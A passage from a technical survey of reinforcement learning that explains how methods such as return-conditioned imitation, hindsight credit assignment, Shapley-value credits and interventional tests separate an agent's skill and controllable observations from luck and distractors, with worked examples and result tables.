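Suppose an agent chose equally often a safe option that always gives a reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every attempt in its log that earned 10 was a gamble. A model trained on this log will therefore gamble whenever we ask it for 10, and it will earn 1 on average instead of 5.

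A longer log does not help, even though the luck in this example is ordinary noise and nothing that decides whether a gamble wins also influenced the choice to gamble. Selecting attempts by their outcome creates a link between the choice and the luck. Nine in ten gambles lose, yet among the attempts that earned 10, every gamble won. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent's own trials reveal the effects of its actions, but this does not prevent the error. Their argument concerns the probability of an outcome given an action, while the model learns the probability of an action given an outcome.

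Asking for 5 would solve this particular problem, since only the safe option pays 5. That isn't always enough. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling task in which the safe action always pays 1. One of its two gambles also pays 1 half the time, but loses 2.5 on average. If the log contains each action equally often, a third of the attempts that earned 1 were gambles. A model asked for 1 copies this mixture and earns

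2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

They also tested two games. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Part of the data came from a player that put every piece in that column, which wins only if the opponent doesn't block it. In a version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the agent gets a reward of 1 for building a tile worth 128. The best possible average return is 1 in all three tasks.

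| Task | Conditioned on return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning estimates each action's value from logged data and errs on the low side. Paster and colleagues propose ESPER as the remedy. The 0.80 figure for Connect Four is doubtful, because in the paper's text the best average return there is 0.2, or 60% of games won. In 2048, the return-conditioned model did no better with five million steps of data than with 250,000.

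Paster and colleagues prove when imitation of this kind can work. With unlimited data, a model reliably reaches the goal we ask for if and only if

P(next state | history, goal reached) = P(next state | history)

where the history includes the action just taken. In other words, learning that an attempt reached its goal must not reveal anything about how the environment responded. A return of 10 fails this test, because it reveals that the gamble won.

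ESPER replaces the return with a number that passes this test. One neural network sorts the attempts into groups, and another predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the group label. Training encourages labels that help predict the agent's actions but don't help predict the next state. ESPER then computes the average return of each group and trains the policy on that average. In the example with the safe option, the gambles would form one group with an average of 1 and the safe choices another with an average of 5. Asking for 5 selects the safe option, and no group has an average of 10.

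The remedy needs a reasonably good predictor of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that training two networks against each other is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The weakness it addresses comes from what the model learns to predict, so larger models have it too. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, 2026) still rate Decision Transformer as failing all five of their criteria for assigning credit, including that an action with no effect should receive no credit.

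### One branch for skill and one for luck

Li and colleagues designed a task called SkillLuck to test whether a method can distinguish good decisions from lucky outcomes. The agent's first choice leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, one final action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. On the luck branch, the reward depends on a coin flip, whatever the agent does.

An agent that picks every action at random succeeds half the time on either branch. If we train a new agent to imitate the successful attempts, the probability of each action changes by a simple rule:

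new π(a|s) = π(a|s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

On the skill branch, every success ended with the right last action, so the new agent always chooses that action there. But half of the successes came from the luck branch, so the new agent still takes that branch half the time. Its success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If this agent now makes its own attempts and we train it to imitate its successes, two thirds of those successes come from the skill branch. The success rate rises to 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.83, and another round raises it to 0.9, because the odds of choosing the skill branch double each round. With a reward of 0 or 1 and enough attempts per round, repeated imitation never lowers the success rate, so filtering on success works here, but slowly.

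The improvement depends on new attempts. A model trained only on the original log stops at 0.75, no matter how many random attempts the log contains. The sizes of the rewards matter too. In the earlier gambling example, an agent that keeps only attempts that earned 10 will gamble in every round.

Li and colleagues argue that a good method should give the first choice more credit in a successful run on the skill branch than in one on the luck branch. This is reasonable for explaining the run, but less clearly so for guiding the agent's choices. While the agent picks its last action at random, both branches succeed half the time, so switching branches gains nothing. The skill branch becomes the better choice only once the agent has learned which last action to take there.

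### How much the action raised the odds

Researchers have tried to keep the benefit of looking back from the outcome without copying luck. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed estimating how relevant an action was to achieving the outcome that followed. One version of their method uses the return z as the outcome and computes the ratio

P(a | s, z) / π(a | s)

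The numerator is the same probability that a return-conditioned model learns. The difference lies in what happens to it next. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals P(z | s, a) / P(z | s), the factor by which the action raised the probability of that return. Multiplying each return by its ratio and averaging over all attempts therefore recovers the action's true value:

Σ P(z|s) × z × P(a|s,z) / π(a|s) = Σ z × P(z|s,a) = E[return | s, a]

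In the example with the safe option, a return of 10 occurs in 5% of all attempts. The agent gambled in all of these attempts but in only half of attempts overall, so the ratio for the gamble is 2. The calculation gives the correct value of 0.05 × 10 × 2 = 1 for the gamble and 0.5 × 5 × 2 = 5 for the safe option. The losing gambles add nothing to the sum, but they make a return of 10 rare, which lowers the gamble's average. A model that is asked for a return of 10 does not account for this rarity.

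Meulemans and colleagues developed a related method in 2023, called counterfactual contribution analysis. In the notation of Li and colleagues, it gives an action the coefficient

P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

where u describes a later event, usually the reward itself. On the skill branch under random play, the right last action raises the probability of a reward from 0.5 to 1, so its coefficient is 1. The wrong action gets −1. On the luck branch, neither action changes the probability, and both get 0. Li and colleagues write that only the ordinary advantage (an action's value minus the average value in that situation) and their own method give zero there, but with exact probabilities this formula does too.

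The description u must not include a trace of the action, such as which button the agent pressed. If it does, only that action could have produced the event, so the method would credit the action with the whole reward, luck included, and lose its advantage over the basic policy gradient. In practice, a network also has to learn these probabilities. A version of Harutyunyan and colleagues' method that uses a future state instead of the return fails on SkillLuck because both branches end in the same observation.

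### Subtracting luck after the fact

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to estimate the luck in each run and subtract it. In its example, Alice, who is new in town, joins a football game. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and wins the game for them. An ordinary baseline reflects only what Alice knew beforehand, when her team seemed to have an even chance, so the win looks better than expected and learning reinforces all her mistakes. A baseline that includes Megan's ability would have predicted the win, so Alice would get almost no credit for it.

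Including Megan's ability is fair because Alice's play did not cause it. Mao and colleagues used the same principle for the load balancer, but they knew which inputs were beyond the agent's control. Mesnard and colleagues want the agent to find such information itself. The information might be any property of the future, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of whether the day turns out to be rainy.

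Their method computes a summary Φ from the whole run, including what happened after the action. The update is then

(G − V(s, Φ)) × ∇log π(a|s)

where G is the return from that moment and V(s, Φ) is the return that a network predicts from the situation and the summary. Two objectives shape Φ. It should make the prediction accurate, and it should not reveal the action. To enforce the second objective, a further network guesses the action from s and Φ, and training penalises Φ whenever this guess improves on the policy's own probabilities.

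Without the penalty, Φ could make V's prediction of the return perfect by revealing both the action and its result. The difference G − V(s, Φ) would then always be zero, and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent attributes everything to chance. If Φ reveals only some of this information, the baseline removes part of the action's effect. If Φ is independent of the action given the situation, the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as in Mao and colleagues' method, and the difference varies no more than with an ordinary baseline.

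They tested the leak in a simple task where the agent must match a number. Random noise is added to the reward, and the agent then receives feedback that mixes the number, its action and the noise. As the noise increased, an ordinary policy gradient performed much worse, while their method was barely affected. However, their method did worse with very little noise than with stronger noise. Its Φ was not perfectly independent of the action, so the method attributed to chance results that the agent had caused. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

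A larger test shows how much luck can obscure the effect of a decision. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and earn a reward of 1 for opening a door in the last room if it has the key. In each episode, the apples are randomly worth either 1 each or 10 each. The credit for the choice in the first room is shown below for an agent that collects every apple but has not learned to take the key.

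| Baseline and choice | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, key taken | 46 | −44 |
| Ordinary, key left | 45 | −45 |
| Hindsight, key taken | 1 | 1 |
| Hindsight, key left | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary baseline is 55, halfway between the two possible apple totals. The key is worth one point with either baseline, but an agent using the ordinary one has to detect that point among swings of 90. That agent needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while Mesnard and colleagues' agent learned quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1, both agents solved the task.

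They also mixed several tasks within one episode, with rewards ranging from 2 to 100. Their agent learned all the tasks in under 500 million steps, while the ordinary agent still could not do the low-reward tasks after two billion.

### Replaying a run with some actions changed

Li and colleagues assign credit by simulation. They take a finished run, replace some of its actions with new ones drawn from a baseline policy, and replay it from the start. The fall in the return measures how much the replaced actions contributed together.

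They divide this contribution among individual actions using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share a group's gains among its members. To compute it, we replace the actions one at a time in some order and measure how much the return falls each time. An action's credit is the average fall in return from replacing it, taken over all possible orders.

A successful run on the skill branch has an actual return of 1 and two choices that can be replaced with random play, the baseline policy. Replacing the first choice gives an average return of 0.75, because half of the replays stay on the skill branch and succeed, and the others succeed half the time. Replacing only the last choice gives an average of 0.5, and so does replacing both.

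- The first choice accounts for a fall of 0.25 if we replace it first, and of 0 if we replace it after the last choice. Its credit is 0.125.
- The last choice accounts for a fall of 0.5 if we replace it first, and of 0.25 if we replace it after the first choice. Its credit is 0.375.

The two credits add up to 0.5, the difference between the actual return and the average return of random play. Long runs have too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples a few and uses each replay to update every action's credit.

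Li and colleagues then train PPO on these credits instead of the rewards, and more often replay runs that contain high-credit actions. In a task where only the first of 100 actions matters and the noise on each reward has a standard deviation of 10, their agent succeeded in 100% of runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for ordinary PPO. On a 100-step version of SkillLuck, several older methods did as well as the new method or better when there was no noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the new method did best, and both PPO and REINFORCE failed.

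Another task requires up to 25 correct choices in a row and offers a shortcut at every step for less than half the reward. The older methods' performance had collapsed by a length of 15, even though every agent started with one perfect run in memory. The new method kept working at greater lengths, but it needed 16 replays for each attempt and was no more efficient in total simulated steps.

The comparison includes these replayed steps but does not adjust for the advantage of being able to replay. The method needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, which the older methods in these tests did not use. All the training tasks were small, and the method has not yet been tested on video games or simulated robots.

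The credit each step receives also depends on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues computed credits for a perfect run of 13 steps in a small maze with a key and a locked door. Nearly every step received similar credit when the baseline was random play, but the steps after the door received almost none when the baseline was a policy that already walks towards the goal.

### Would the same luck have held?

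These methods describe their results as what would have happened if the agent had acted differently with the same luck. Data alone cannot generally establish this. Mesnard and colleagues borrow an example from Pearl in which a player bets on a hidden fair coin. In the first game, the player wins if the guess matches the coin. In the second, the guess is ignored and the player wins whenever the coin lands heads. Either guess wins half the time in both games, so the player cannot tell them apart no matter how many times they play. Yet after a loss, the other guess would have won in the first game and still lost in the second.

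The player's own experiments don't settle the question either. Schulte and Poupart's result applies to each guess's average outcome, and these averages are identical. Mesnard and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true counterfactual averages given Φ, but only by assuming faithfulness, which excludes coincidences of this kind. A developer can avoid the problem by recording the source of the luck and knowing how it affects the outcome, as the cloud provider did, or by holding it fixed in a simulator, as Sakib did with tool faults.

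Li and colleagues assume that the chance events that follow different actions, or different states, are independent of each other. A replay therefore reuses an observed result if the state and action match the original, and draws a new one if either differs. They note correctly that any Markov decision process can be written this way, but the choice affects the credits. In the greenhouse, replaying a day with the vent shut instead of open would also change the weather, unless the weather is part of the recorded state.

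SkillLuck shows the same problem. Suppose the coin on the luck branch is flipped after the last choice. If the agent would have faced the same coin whatever it chose, the credits in a successful run differ from those under Li and colleagues' rule:

| Successful run | First choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch, new coin for a different last action | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
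| Luck branch, same coin for either last action | 0.25 | 0 |

Under Li and colleagues' rule, the last choice gets credit for a win it did nothing to cause. In a losing run it gets the same amount of blame, so they report that its average credit is zero, but the individual credits are noisier than they need to be.

Li and colleagues' appendix contains a starker case, in which a coin flip adds 0 or 100 points to the reward and the better action adds 1. If both actions get the same flip, the difference between their rewards is always 1, so they give its variance as zero. Under their replay rule, however, the other action would get a new flip unless the coin counted as part of the starting state. With a new flip, the difference could be 1, 101 or −99.

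### Why the best policy survives

Misjudging the luck adds noise but doesn't change which policy is best. In Mesnard and colleagues' method, this is because Φ is independent of the action, so the baseline cancels on average even if its counterfactuals are wrong.

The Shapley credits in a run add up to its return minus the return of a replay in which the baseline policy makes every choice. If we hold the baseline policy fixed, the average return of that replay is the same for every policy we compare. The policy with the highest average total credit therefore also has the highest average return. This argument uses only averages, which are the same under every causal account that fits the data.

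Li and colleagues go further and state that their credits leave the expected policy gradient unchanged. Their proof multiplies a run's total credit by the sum of all its scores, but the stated result multiplies each action's credit by its own score, which gives a different quantity. On SkillLuck under random play, the expected update for the last choice on the skill branch is three quarters of the true gradient.

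When the baseline is the current policy, better actions still receive more credit on average, because an action's average credit equals its true advantage times the probability that a replay still reaches the same situation, which is positive. For that last choice, the probability is 1 if the replay keeps the first choice and 0.5 if it redraws it, which averages to three quarters. If the policy has separate parameters for each situation, this factor changes only the speed of learning. In a neural network, where situations share parameters, unequal factors could change how training trades off performance in one situation against another.

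The choice of causal account matters more when someone uses the credits to explain a single result. In a medical example from Mesnard and colleagues, two thirds of patients recover with a drug and one third recover without it. Two accounts could explain these rates. In the first, a third of patients always recover, a third never do, and a third recover only with the drug. In the second, two thirds recover only with the drug, and the rest recover only without it. If a treated patient recovered, the probability that the drug made the difference is one half under the first account and one under the second.

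Under both accounts, the drug raises the recovery rate by a third on average, so a doctor learns the same policy from either. But the estimates for individual patients have a mean square of 1/6 under the first account and 1 under the second. Mesnard and colleagues therefore recommend using whichever account gives the least noise, regardless of which is true. That is sound advice for training a policy, but the lower noise gives a patient no reason to believe the first account.

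## Robots that must find out which observations they control

The reacher is a simulated arm with two joints that has to touch a target with its fingertip. Its controller needs only six readings. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) added 100 irrelevant readings. An agent trained on all 106 scored 8 points out of a possible 1,000, while an agent given only the six relevant readings scored 925.

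They tested six simulated machines from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks. Each machine has between 5 and 24 real readings, such as joint angles and speeds. The easy version adds 6 distractors, which are readings that neither respond to the agent's actions nor affect the task. The medium version adds 50 and the hard version 100. In the medium and hard versions, more than half of the distractors resemble real readings in scale, variance and smoothness. Others fluctuate on their own, or rise during an episode as a walking robot's reward does.

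The best policy is therefore the same with or without distractors. They are only noise to an agent that learns from its own trials. With enough training it could learn to ignore them, but 300,000 steps were far too few for the reacher. One remedy is to delete the irrelevant readings before training, but the method that chooses which ones to delete also has to learn from data, and a hidden common cause can mislead it there.

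### Predicting the action

One simple filter measures the mutual information between each reading and the agent's actions and keeps the readings with the highest values. Another, called inverse dynamics, trains a model to predict the action from the observations before and after it, and keeps the readings that help the prediction. Pathak and colleagues used inverse dynamics to make a curiosity-driven agent ignore moving leaves.

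Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, worked out when inverse dynamics can succeed. Their example is an agent that walks through a park beside a pond, with a camera that shows the path and also the ducks. The agent's position s is endogenous and the arrangement of the ducks ξ is exogenous. In what they call an exogenous block MDP, the two evolve separately:

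P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) P(ξ′ | ξ)

Each image can come from only one combination of s and ξ, so a good enough encoder could recover the position from it. The model is stricter than the one Dietterich and colleagues used for the cellular network, where demand could change the load on each frequency band, because the ducks never affect the agent's movement.

Bayes' rule shows why a model that predicts actions can ignore the ducks. For successive images x and x′,

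P(a | x, x′) = π(a|x) P(s′|s,a) / Σ_b π(b|x) P(s′|s,b)

The probability of the ducks' movement is the same for every action, so it cancels. If the policy that collected the data also did not depend on the ducks, then π(a|x) = π(a|s), and the right-hand side does not depend on them either. The smallest encoder that predicts the action as well as possible will leave them out.

An encoder trained to predict the action taken between consecutive observations may leave out too much. Suppose a trolley on a circular track with twelve stations, numbered 0 to 11, can move one station forward, move one back, or stay. An encoder that records only the station number modulo 3 retains enough to predict every action perfectly, but it cannot tell stations 0, 3, 6 and 9 apart. Predicting the first action from an observation two steps later requires distinguishing between them. A trolley that goes from station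 1 to station 3 in two steps must have started by moving forward, while one that goes from station 1 to station 0 must have started by moving back or staying.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called AC-State in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. It predicts the action taken at the current observation from that observation and one up to K steps later, and penalises the encoder for keeping more information than it needs. They tested it on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys. The method recovered the nine positions exactly, while the one-step version merged three of them.

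The proof by Lamb and colleagues requires a finite number of controllable states that respond deterministically to actions, each reachable from any other in at most D steps. The data must come from a policy that ignores the exogenous part and tries every action in every controllable state. They point out that these conditions exclude continuous control, as well as robots that can get stuck or damage themselves.

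The original proof by Lamb and colleagues also wrongly assumed that looking D steps ahead was enough. In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found a system of four states with D = 3 that needs four steps. The method may need as many as 2D² + D steps, which is 21 when D = 3. If the system runs in cycles, so that each state can recur only at multiples of some period, the method can fail however many steps it uses. Levine and colleagues' correction adds a second model that predicts the next encoded state from the current one and the action.

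Inverse dynamics also works in some continuous systems that the proofs do not cover. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained an encoder on images of two dots, one that moved with the action and one that moved at random. The encoder kept the two coordinates of the controllable dot and discarded the other dot. The researchers warn, however, that a biased policy could create distractors that correlate with the agent's actions even though the agent cannot control them, and that the encoder might keep these.

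### Learning actions from video

Learning inverse dynamics requires a record of the actions, which ordinary video does not have. To train robots on such video anyway, researchers use latent action models. One network compares two frames and compresses the change between them into a short code, the latent action. Another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. If only the robot moves, the code has to describe what the robot did, and a small set of labelled examples is then enough to translate codes into motor commands.

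In a video with a busy background, the code describes the background too. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear latent action model and connects it to principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. If passers-by change more pixels than the robot does, the code will mostly describe the passers-by. More footage doesn't help, because the passers-by do account for most of the change.

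In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) proved for the linear case that the code that predicts best must contain information about the next background whenever the background varies enough. They also showed this leak in a large model, using pairs of videos in which different robots make the same movement. They computed a code from the current frame of one robot and the next frame of the other, then applied it to the first robot. The predicted picture resembled the second robot, so the code had carried over that robot's appearance as well as its movement.

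A few action labels help a great deal. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark with moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. Labelling 2.5% of the data and using the labels while training the latent action model raised performance 4.2-fold on average, to 44% of what imitation achieves when every action has a label. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves that, with exogenous noise, learning from video alone can take exponentially more data than learning from video with actions.

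Several groups have since looked for substitutes for action labels. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) used an existing image-segmentation model to outline the robot and counted prediction errors only inside the outline. On four simulated robots with distractors present, this raised the return from 8% to 36% of an expert's. A method trained on 128,000 action labels reached 57%. In *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model to ignore the distractors and trained on its description of the scene. Success rates rose up to sixfold, although newer vision-language models sometimes did worse than older ones.

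Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) achieved the best recent result without labels or outlines in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*. They train a compact summary of each frame to distinguish that frame from its neighbours in the video. The robot's pose helps with this, but a wall doesn't, because it looks the same in every frame. A background that only shifts sideways doesn't help either, because the comparison can match features anywhere in the picture. The table gives averages over four simulated robots. The first column of numbers shows how much of the code's response to motion comes from the background.

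| Method | Background's share | Normalised return, 32 labelled trajectories for decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting pixels (LAPO) | 76% | 0.10 |
| Predicting learned features (LAOM) | 40% | 0.18 |
| Robot outlines (MaskLAM) | 19% | 0.21 |
| Picking out the frame (Agent-State LAM) | 9% | 0.37 |
| LAOM with 128,000 action labels | 25% | 0.41 |

The new method performs nearly as well as the one with labels, and most of the gap comes from one robot, the walker. The new method assumes that the robot's pose changes more distinctively from frame to frame than anything else in view. A wall clock with a sweeping second hand could break this assumption, because the hand's position would identify each frame.

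Lee and colleagues also assume that whoever acted in the video ignored the exogenous part of the scene. Efroni and colleagues need the same assumption to cancel the effect of the ducks. People in real videos often react to what happens around them, and the filter can then give wrong results even with a complete record of their actions.

### A distractor that outranks a joint

Suppose a person steers a robot with a joystick while a machine next door shakes the room. The vibration C jogs the operator's hand, and a sensor on the wall also picks it up. Liu and colleagues describe this situation with three equations:

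a = C + e₁

s′ = βa + e₂

d = C + e₃

Here a is the action, s′ is the joint reading that follows it, and d is the wall sensor reading. C has mean 0 and variance 1, and the e terms are independent noise. The action moves the joint but has no effect on the wall sensor.

For example, suppose β is 1, e₁ and e₃ each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and e₂ has a standard deviation of 2 because the joint is loose.

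| | Joint | Wall sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the action (bits) | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Mean squared error when predicting the action from it | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Change in its average when someone sets the action 1 higher | 1 | 0 |

Both filters rank the wall sensor above the joint. Inverse dynamics fails because the policy π(a|x) now depends on the vibration, which the wall sensor reveals. The exogenous part therefore no longer drops out of the formula. Only the last row separates the two readings, and measuring it requires someone to set the action.

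### Randomising the actions

Liu and colleagues' method, Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), does this before training begins.

1. The robot runs 80 episodes of 200 steps under a probe policy, which moves the joints in smooth waves with slight feedback from the robot's state. It runs another 80 from the same range of starting positions, with every action drawn independently at random.
2. For each reading in each episode, the method computes the average size of its change over 1, 5 and 10 steps. The longer gaps catch effects that take time to arrive.
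3. For each gap, a Welch t-test compares the 80 averages from one group with the 80 from the other. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the reading behaves the same way in both groups. The method takes the smallest of the three p-values and multiplies it by 3, to allow for having tried three gaps.
4. The method sorts all m readings by p-value. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keeps the first k readings.

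Step 4 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is meant to keep the false-discovery rate, the expected share of distractors among the selected readings, below 5%. Simply applying a 5% threshold to each reading would select about five of the reacher's 100 distractors by chance, almost as many as the six real readings. Under the procedure, the real readings pass if the sixth smallest p-value is at most 0.0028, a threshold at which 100 distractors produce 0.28 false alarms on average.

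The vibration can't mislead this test because the method compares two groups of episodes, as a drug trial compares two groups of patients, instead of correlating readings with actions. The wall sensor shakes equally in both groups, while the joint moves differently when the commands are random. The vibration may influence the actions in the probe group, as long as it doesn't influence which episodes belong to that group. On a real robot, it would therefore be wise to mix the two kinds of episode. If all the episodes with random commands came last, a room that warmed up during the day would make the thermometer look controllable.

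### What the filters did for the robots

The agents then trained on the readings that each filter had selected. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Task and distractors | All readings | Mutual information | IBD | Real readings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, hard | 8 | 13 | 907 | 925 |
| Walker, medium | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| Walker, hard | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |
| Cheetah, hard | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
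| Finger, medium | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| Hopper, medium | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues report that in 11 of 12 settings, all except the finger, IBD matched the agent given only the real readings. The 11 include the hopper, where both agents failed.

On the walker with 50 distractors, the agent that kept every reading scored 902, while the one that filtered them with IBD scored 792. IBD's selection probably didn't cause the gap, since an agent given exactly the real readings scored only 785. The walker has 24 real readings, and the agent seems to learn well even with about twice as many distractors, so a filter has little to add. Both filtered agents' scores also varied by more than 100 points between runs, so part of the gap may be chance.

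Inverse dynamics did better than mutual information, but on the reacher with 50 distractors its agent scored 28, compared with 929 for IBD. It had selected four of the six real readings and two distractors. The two missing real readings are a likelier cause of the low score than the two distractors, which Liu and colleagues blame, because an agent with no filter scored 748 when it had all six real readings and six distractors.

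The appended distractors share no hidden cause with the actions, so Liu and colleagues ran another test in which a slowly varying hidden signal disturbs the probe policy's actions and also drives 12 new distractors. On the walker, mutual information selected an average of 11.8 of the 12, inverse dynamics 8.4 and IBD 0.2. The F1 score measures selection accuracy from 0 to 1, penalising both wrongly selected and missed readings. Averaged over three robots, the score for mutual information fell from 0.92 without the hidden signal to 0.40 with it, while the score for IBD stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. Liu and colleagues did not train agents on these selections.

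The 0.92 is surprising because agents trained on observations selected using mutual information did very badly in the main experiment, which had the same 50 distractors and no hidden signal. Either the selections were worse there, or losing a reading or two is enough to make these robots perform very badly.

A more important gap is that inverse dynamics and mutual information had data only from the probe policy, while IBD also had data from random actions. When actions are random, the hidden signal no longer influences them, so the wall sensor's mutual information with the action would fall to zero, and the exogenous part would again cancel in the inverse dynamics formula. Lamb and colleagues collected data with random actions in the simpler version of their method. The experiment shows that data from random actions can solve the problem, but not that IBD uses it better than the older filters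 would.

### What the test can miss

IBD detects weak effects well. When Liu and colleagues mixed a small controllable component into otherwise exogenous readings, IBD detected all of these readings once the component reached about 5%. But it measures only how much a reading changes from step to step. If an action raises the average level of a reading without making it fluctuate more or less, IBD will usually miss it. Liu and colleagues constructed six such readings for each of three robots, and IBD detected at most 7% of them. When they added a test of average levels, the combined method detected them all, with little loss of accuracy.

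The false-discovery rate was also higher than intended, at 8.7% instead of 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds only if the p-values do not depend on one another in certain ways, and here they probably do. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction admitted no distractors and missed only slightly more real readings.

A harder problem is that some effects appear only in certain situations. Seitzer and colleagues' robot arm, for example, could influence an object only when the object was within reach. If random movements never bring the arm to the object, the object's position looks exogenous. Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, conclude that testing first and exploring afterwards is not enough in general, because an agent may have to plan how to reach the state where its action has an effect.

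Their own algorithm alternates between finding controllable variables and using them to reach new states, where it tests again. They prove that the number of trials it needs grows with the number of combinations of values the controllable variables can take, and only logarithmically with the total number of variables. With 100 on–off variables, 6 of them controllable, there are 64 such combinations, compared with about 10³⁰ for all 100. The result covers only discrete variables.

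### The traffic light

Even a perfect test of controllability can select the wrong readings. A car cannot change a traffic light by braking or accelerating, so the light behaves the same under random actions as under any others. IBD would classify it as a distractor and delete it.

Suppose that driving through a green light earns 1 point, driving through a red light loses 10, and waiting earns nothing. The light is red half the time. A car that observes the light can earn an average of 0.5 points per junction by driving only on green. A car that doesn't observe it would lose an average of 4.5 points each time it drove through, so its best policy is always to wait.

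*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) proves that inverse dynamics has the same weakness. In its example, the best policy using features learned this way achieves half the optimal return. Training the features to predict the current reward as well doesn't necessarily help. If two situations give the same reward now and differ only in which action will be rewarded next, the current reward doesn't distinguish them.

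The guarantees for exogenous block MDPs assume that the reward doesn't depend on the exogenous part, which avoids the problem. The benchmark avoids it too, because all its real readings are controllable. For the reacher, this depends on how the designers described the target. Two of its six readings give the target's position relative to the fingertip, which changes whenever the arm moves. If those readings gave the target's coordinates in the room instead, no action would affect them, and IBD would delete the information the arm needs most. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) acknowledges this limitation for goals in general. Its remedy is to let the agent adjust the representation once it starts training on a reward.

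IBD and inverse dynamics can treat a level-crossing barrier differently. The car cannot raise or lower the barrier, so IBD would delete it. Inverse dynamics would probably keep it, because a lowered barrier explains why a car that accelerated did not get through. Lamb and colleagues deliberately define the relevant state to include such obstacles. Both filters would delete the traffic light, because the car cannot control it and it does not physically block the car.

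Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their encoder may discard information a later task needs, and consider this "a feature rather than a bug". *CF-JEPA* (2026) likewise uses only the controllable part for control. Ignoring the rest is reasonable for a robot that only has to move itself or an object to a given position, but not for driving or running the cellular network.

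Some methods sort information by whether it relates to the reward as well as by whether the agent can control it. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), an earlier method called Denoised MDP distinguished all four combinations but treated only the controllable, reward-related part as useful. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) predict the reward from both reward-related groups, including the one the agent cannot control, which would contain a traffic light. On tasks without distractors, their model scored 14% higher than the pretrained model it builds on.

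Selecting readings by reward again risks keeping some that are only correlated with it. Some of Liu and colleagues' distractors rise during an episode as the reward does, so they predict it but don't help the agent. An uncontrollable reading is worth keeping if it changes which action is best, and random actions can reveal this too. In the driving example, moving off instead of waiting gains 1 point at green and loses 10 at red, so the light matters. A reading that merely rises with the reward would not change the difference in reward between the two actions. This test needs a reward and many trials under each condition, whereas IBD can run before anyone has chosen a task.

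### Random actions outside the simulator

In simulation, the whole procedure takes 32,000 steps, about a tenth of the training budget, and runs in two to three minutes on one processor core. The robot does it once, and the selection also works for other learning algorithms. A real robot that acts 20 times a second would need about 27 minutes of movement, plus the time to return it to a starting position 160 times.

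The danger of random exploration is a bigger problem than the time it takes. Random commands at full strength can strip a gearbox or injure a bystander, and a car cannot safely brake and accelerate at random in traffic. Liu and colleagues say that hardware would need a protocol for safe exploration, but they do not provide one.

Their theory allows gentler tests, because the random actions can follow any distribution that is independent of the hidden causes. An engineer could add small random nudges to the commands of a controller already known to be safe, but this would weaken the signal. If the nudges halve the difference between the two groups, the robot needs about four times as many episodes, or 640 instead of 160. Lamb and colleagues' planning version takes only one random action at the start of each trip to a chosen goal, trains the model to predict that action, and has the planner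 choose the rest. The random action still has to be safe wherever the trip begins.

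## Recorded data in which a hidden cause moved both action and outcome

Random braking in traffic is dangerous, so developers often train driving programs on recordings of people driving. The recordings may omit something the drivers could see. In Schulte and Poupart's example, people brake for tail lights that the drone footage does not show. The example comes from *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022).

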